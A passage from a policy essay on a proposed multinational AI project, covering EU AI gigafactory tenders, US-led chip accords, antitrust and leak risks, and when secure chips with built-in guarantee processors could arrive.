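Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), governments will jointly buy time on machines that private consortia build and run. Each consortium must protect its own site and should use the latest processors on the market, which Stan expects to be American. The tender's strictest security rules are legal ones, which require an organisation under EU control to lead each consortium and operational data to stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign laws. These rules might block a foreign court order, but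 they would not help anyone find a hidden circuit in an imported chip.

Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have as much computing power as 525,000 H100 chips. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports hopes that such large and predictable demand will encourage companies to design processors in Europe. The same demand could help pay for guarantee processors if the consortia jointly required them in a later order.

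Agreements led by the United States have other purposes. Pax Silica, a declaration it launched with several partners in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI and chip companies made voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Each company would improve its own controls and pool nothing, but the accord does bring the main chipmaker and several of its largest customers into one agreement.

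The United States and China have agreed to even less. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A working incident channel would require little of either side and could lead to larger steps, since each could see whether the other reported its accidents honestly.

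### Bureaucracy, antitrust law and outside rivals

Brundage concedes that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would limit the danger by leaving private companies the work they do better, such as building chips, and by avoiding voting rules that let the most cautious member decide everything. He would also plan in advance how to close the project if it failed. Intelsat is an encouraging example because it hired companies to develop its satellites, made most decisions unanimously and covered every inhabited continent within five years.

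The gigafactories are less encouraging. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations, more than three years later. The governments listed in the tender had already promised to buy computing time. Yet EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced in November that one deadline would move from December to February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit the money. Budget procedures could also delay a conditional contract between governments, even after every minister had agreed to it.

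Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is another obstacle. Brundage says the law has no exception for safety and suspects that at least some of his plan would need special permission from governments. The risk probably varies with the task. Rivals already work together on the open root of trust Caliptra, so a published design for a guarantee processor should be among the easier parts. Buyers who jointly refused to purchase chips without one would face more legal risk, as would companies that agreed to delay their models. Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting the requirement themselves.

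A rival outside the project might also catch up. Brundage expects members to watch for this with the intelligence methods they already use, and to keep their lead by pooling chips and talent. But improvements in research methods will help outsiders too. Suppose the project has ten times as much compute as its nearest rival and has just trained a model that could help design biological weapons. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the rival could train a similar model about 27 months later with the chips it already has.

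Brundage argues that the project would still be ahead of outside rivals, because it would have improved as well. This argument is good for threats that the stronger side can defend against, which may include cyberattacks, but weaker for biological weapons, which might be dangerous however good the project's AI was. Brundage accepts this and suggests that members use their lead to strengthen other defences, including physical protection against disease. Outside rivals would also limit how long the project could pause if it ran into a safety problem.

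Each new member gives more people access to secrets. If every member had a 5% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others, three members would have a 14% chance of at least one leak in a year and twelve would have a 46% chance. Twelve separate projects would also have a 46% chance, but a leak from one would expose only that project's work, whereas a leak from a joint project could expose the best work of all twelve. The danger is small in the first step, when members mostly share a hardware design they intend to publish anyway. It grows when they pool their research, which is a reason to let members join the hardware work freely but give them access to secrets much more slowly.

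### Would the hardware arrive in time?

The hardest objection to answer is that secure chips may arrive too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if work began in January 2027, the first chips with built-in guarantee processors would arrive between 2028 and 2031.

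European plans have the same problem. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an EU envoy's view from the end of November. Those 12-18 months would end between November 2027 and May 2028, just before the gigafactories are due to open.

The forecast could be wrong, since the AI Futures Project had only just shortened its estimates sharply and could lengthen them again. Secure hardware would also remain useful after such AI arrived, because there would be more dangerous models to protect and more powerful tools for designing and checking chips. But a plan that works only if AI progresses slowly would be risky, so the partners should begin with measures that do not need new chips.

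Companies and countries could start at once by getting legal permission to cooperate, setting up a register of chips, agreeing on shared rules for vetting staff, and forming joint teams to test one another's defences by attacking them. For existing chips, they could use confidential computing, signed records and tamper-evident seals, with guards from several countries to make up for the chips' weak protection against physical attacks. Companies could adopt most of these measures without revealing their research, and each measure would be useful even if the larger project never happened.

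The next group needs new equipment but not a new AI chip. It includes a small, secure site for running finished models, network cards that check traffic between servers, and a prototype guarantee processor built around a dummy chip. These would let rival engineers work together before anything valuable was at stake.

Built-in guarantee processors and casings that disable a chip would be installed last, but the partners would have to order them before chipmakers settled the architecture of the next generation. The conditional contract to buy secure chips should therefore be among the first documents the partners sign.
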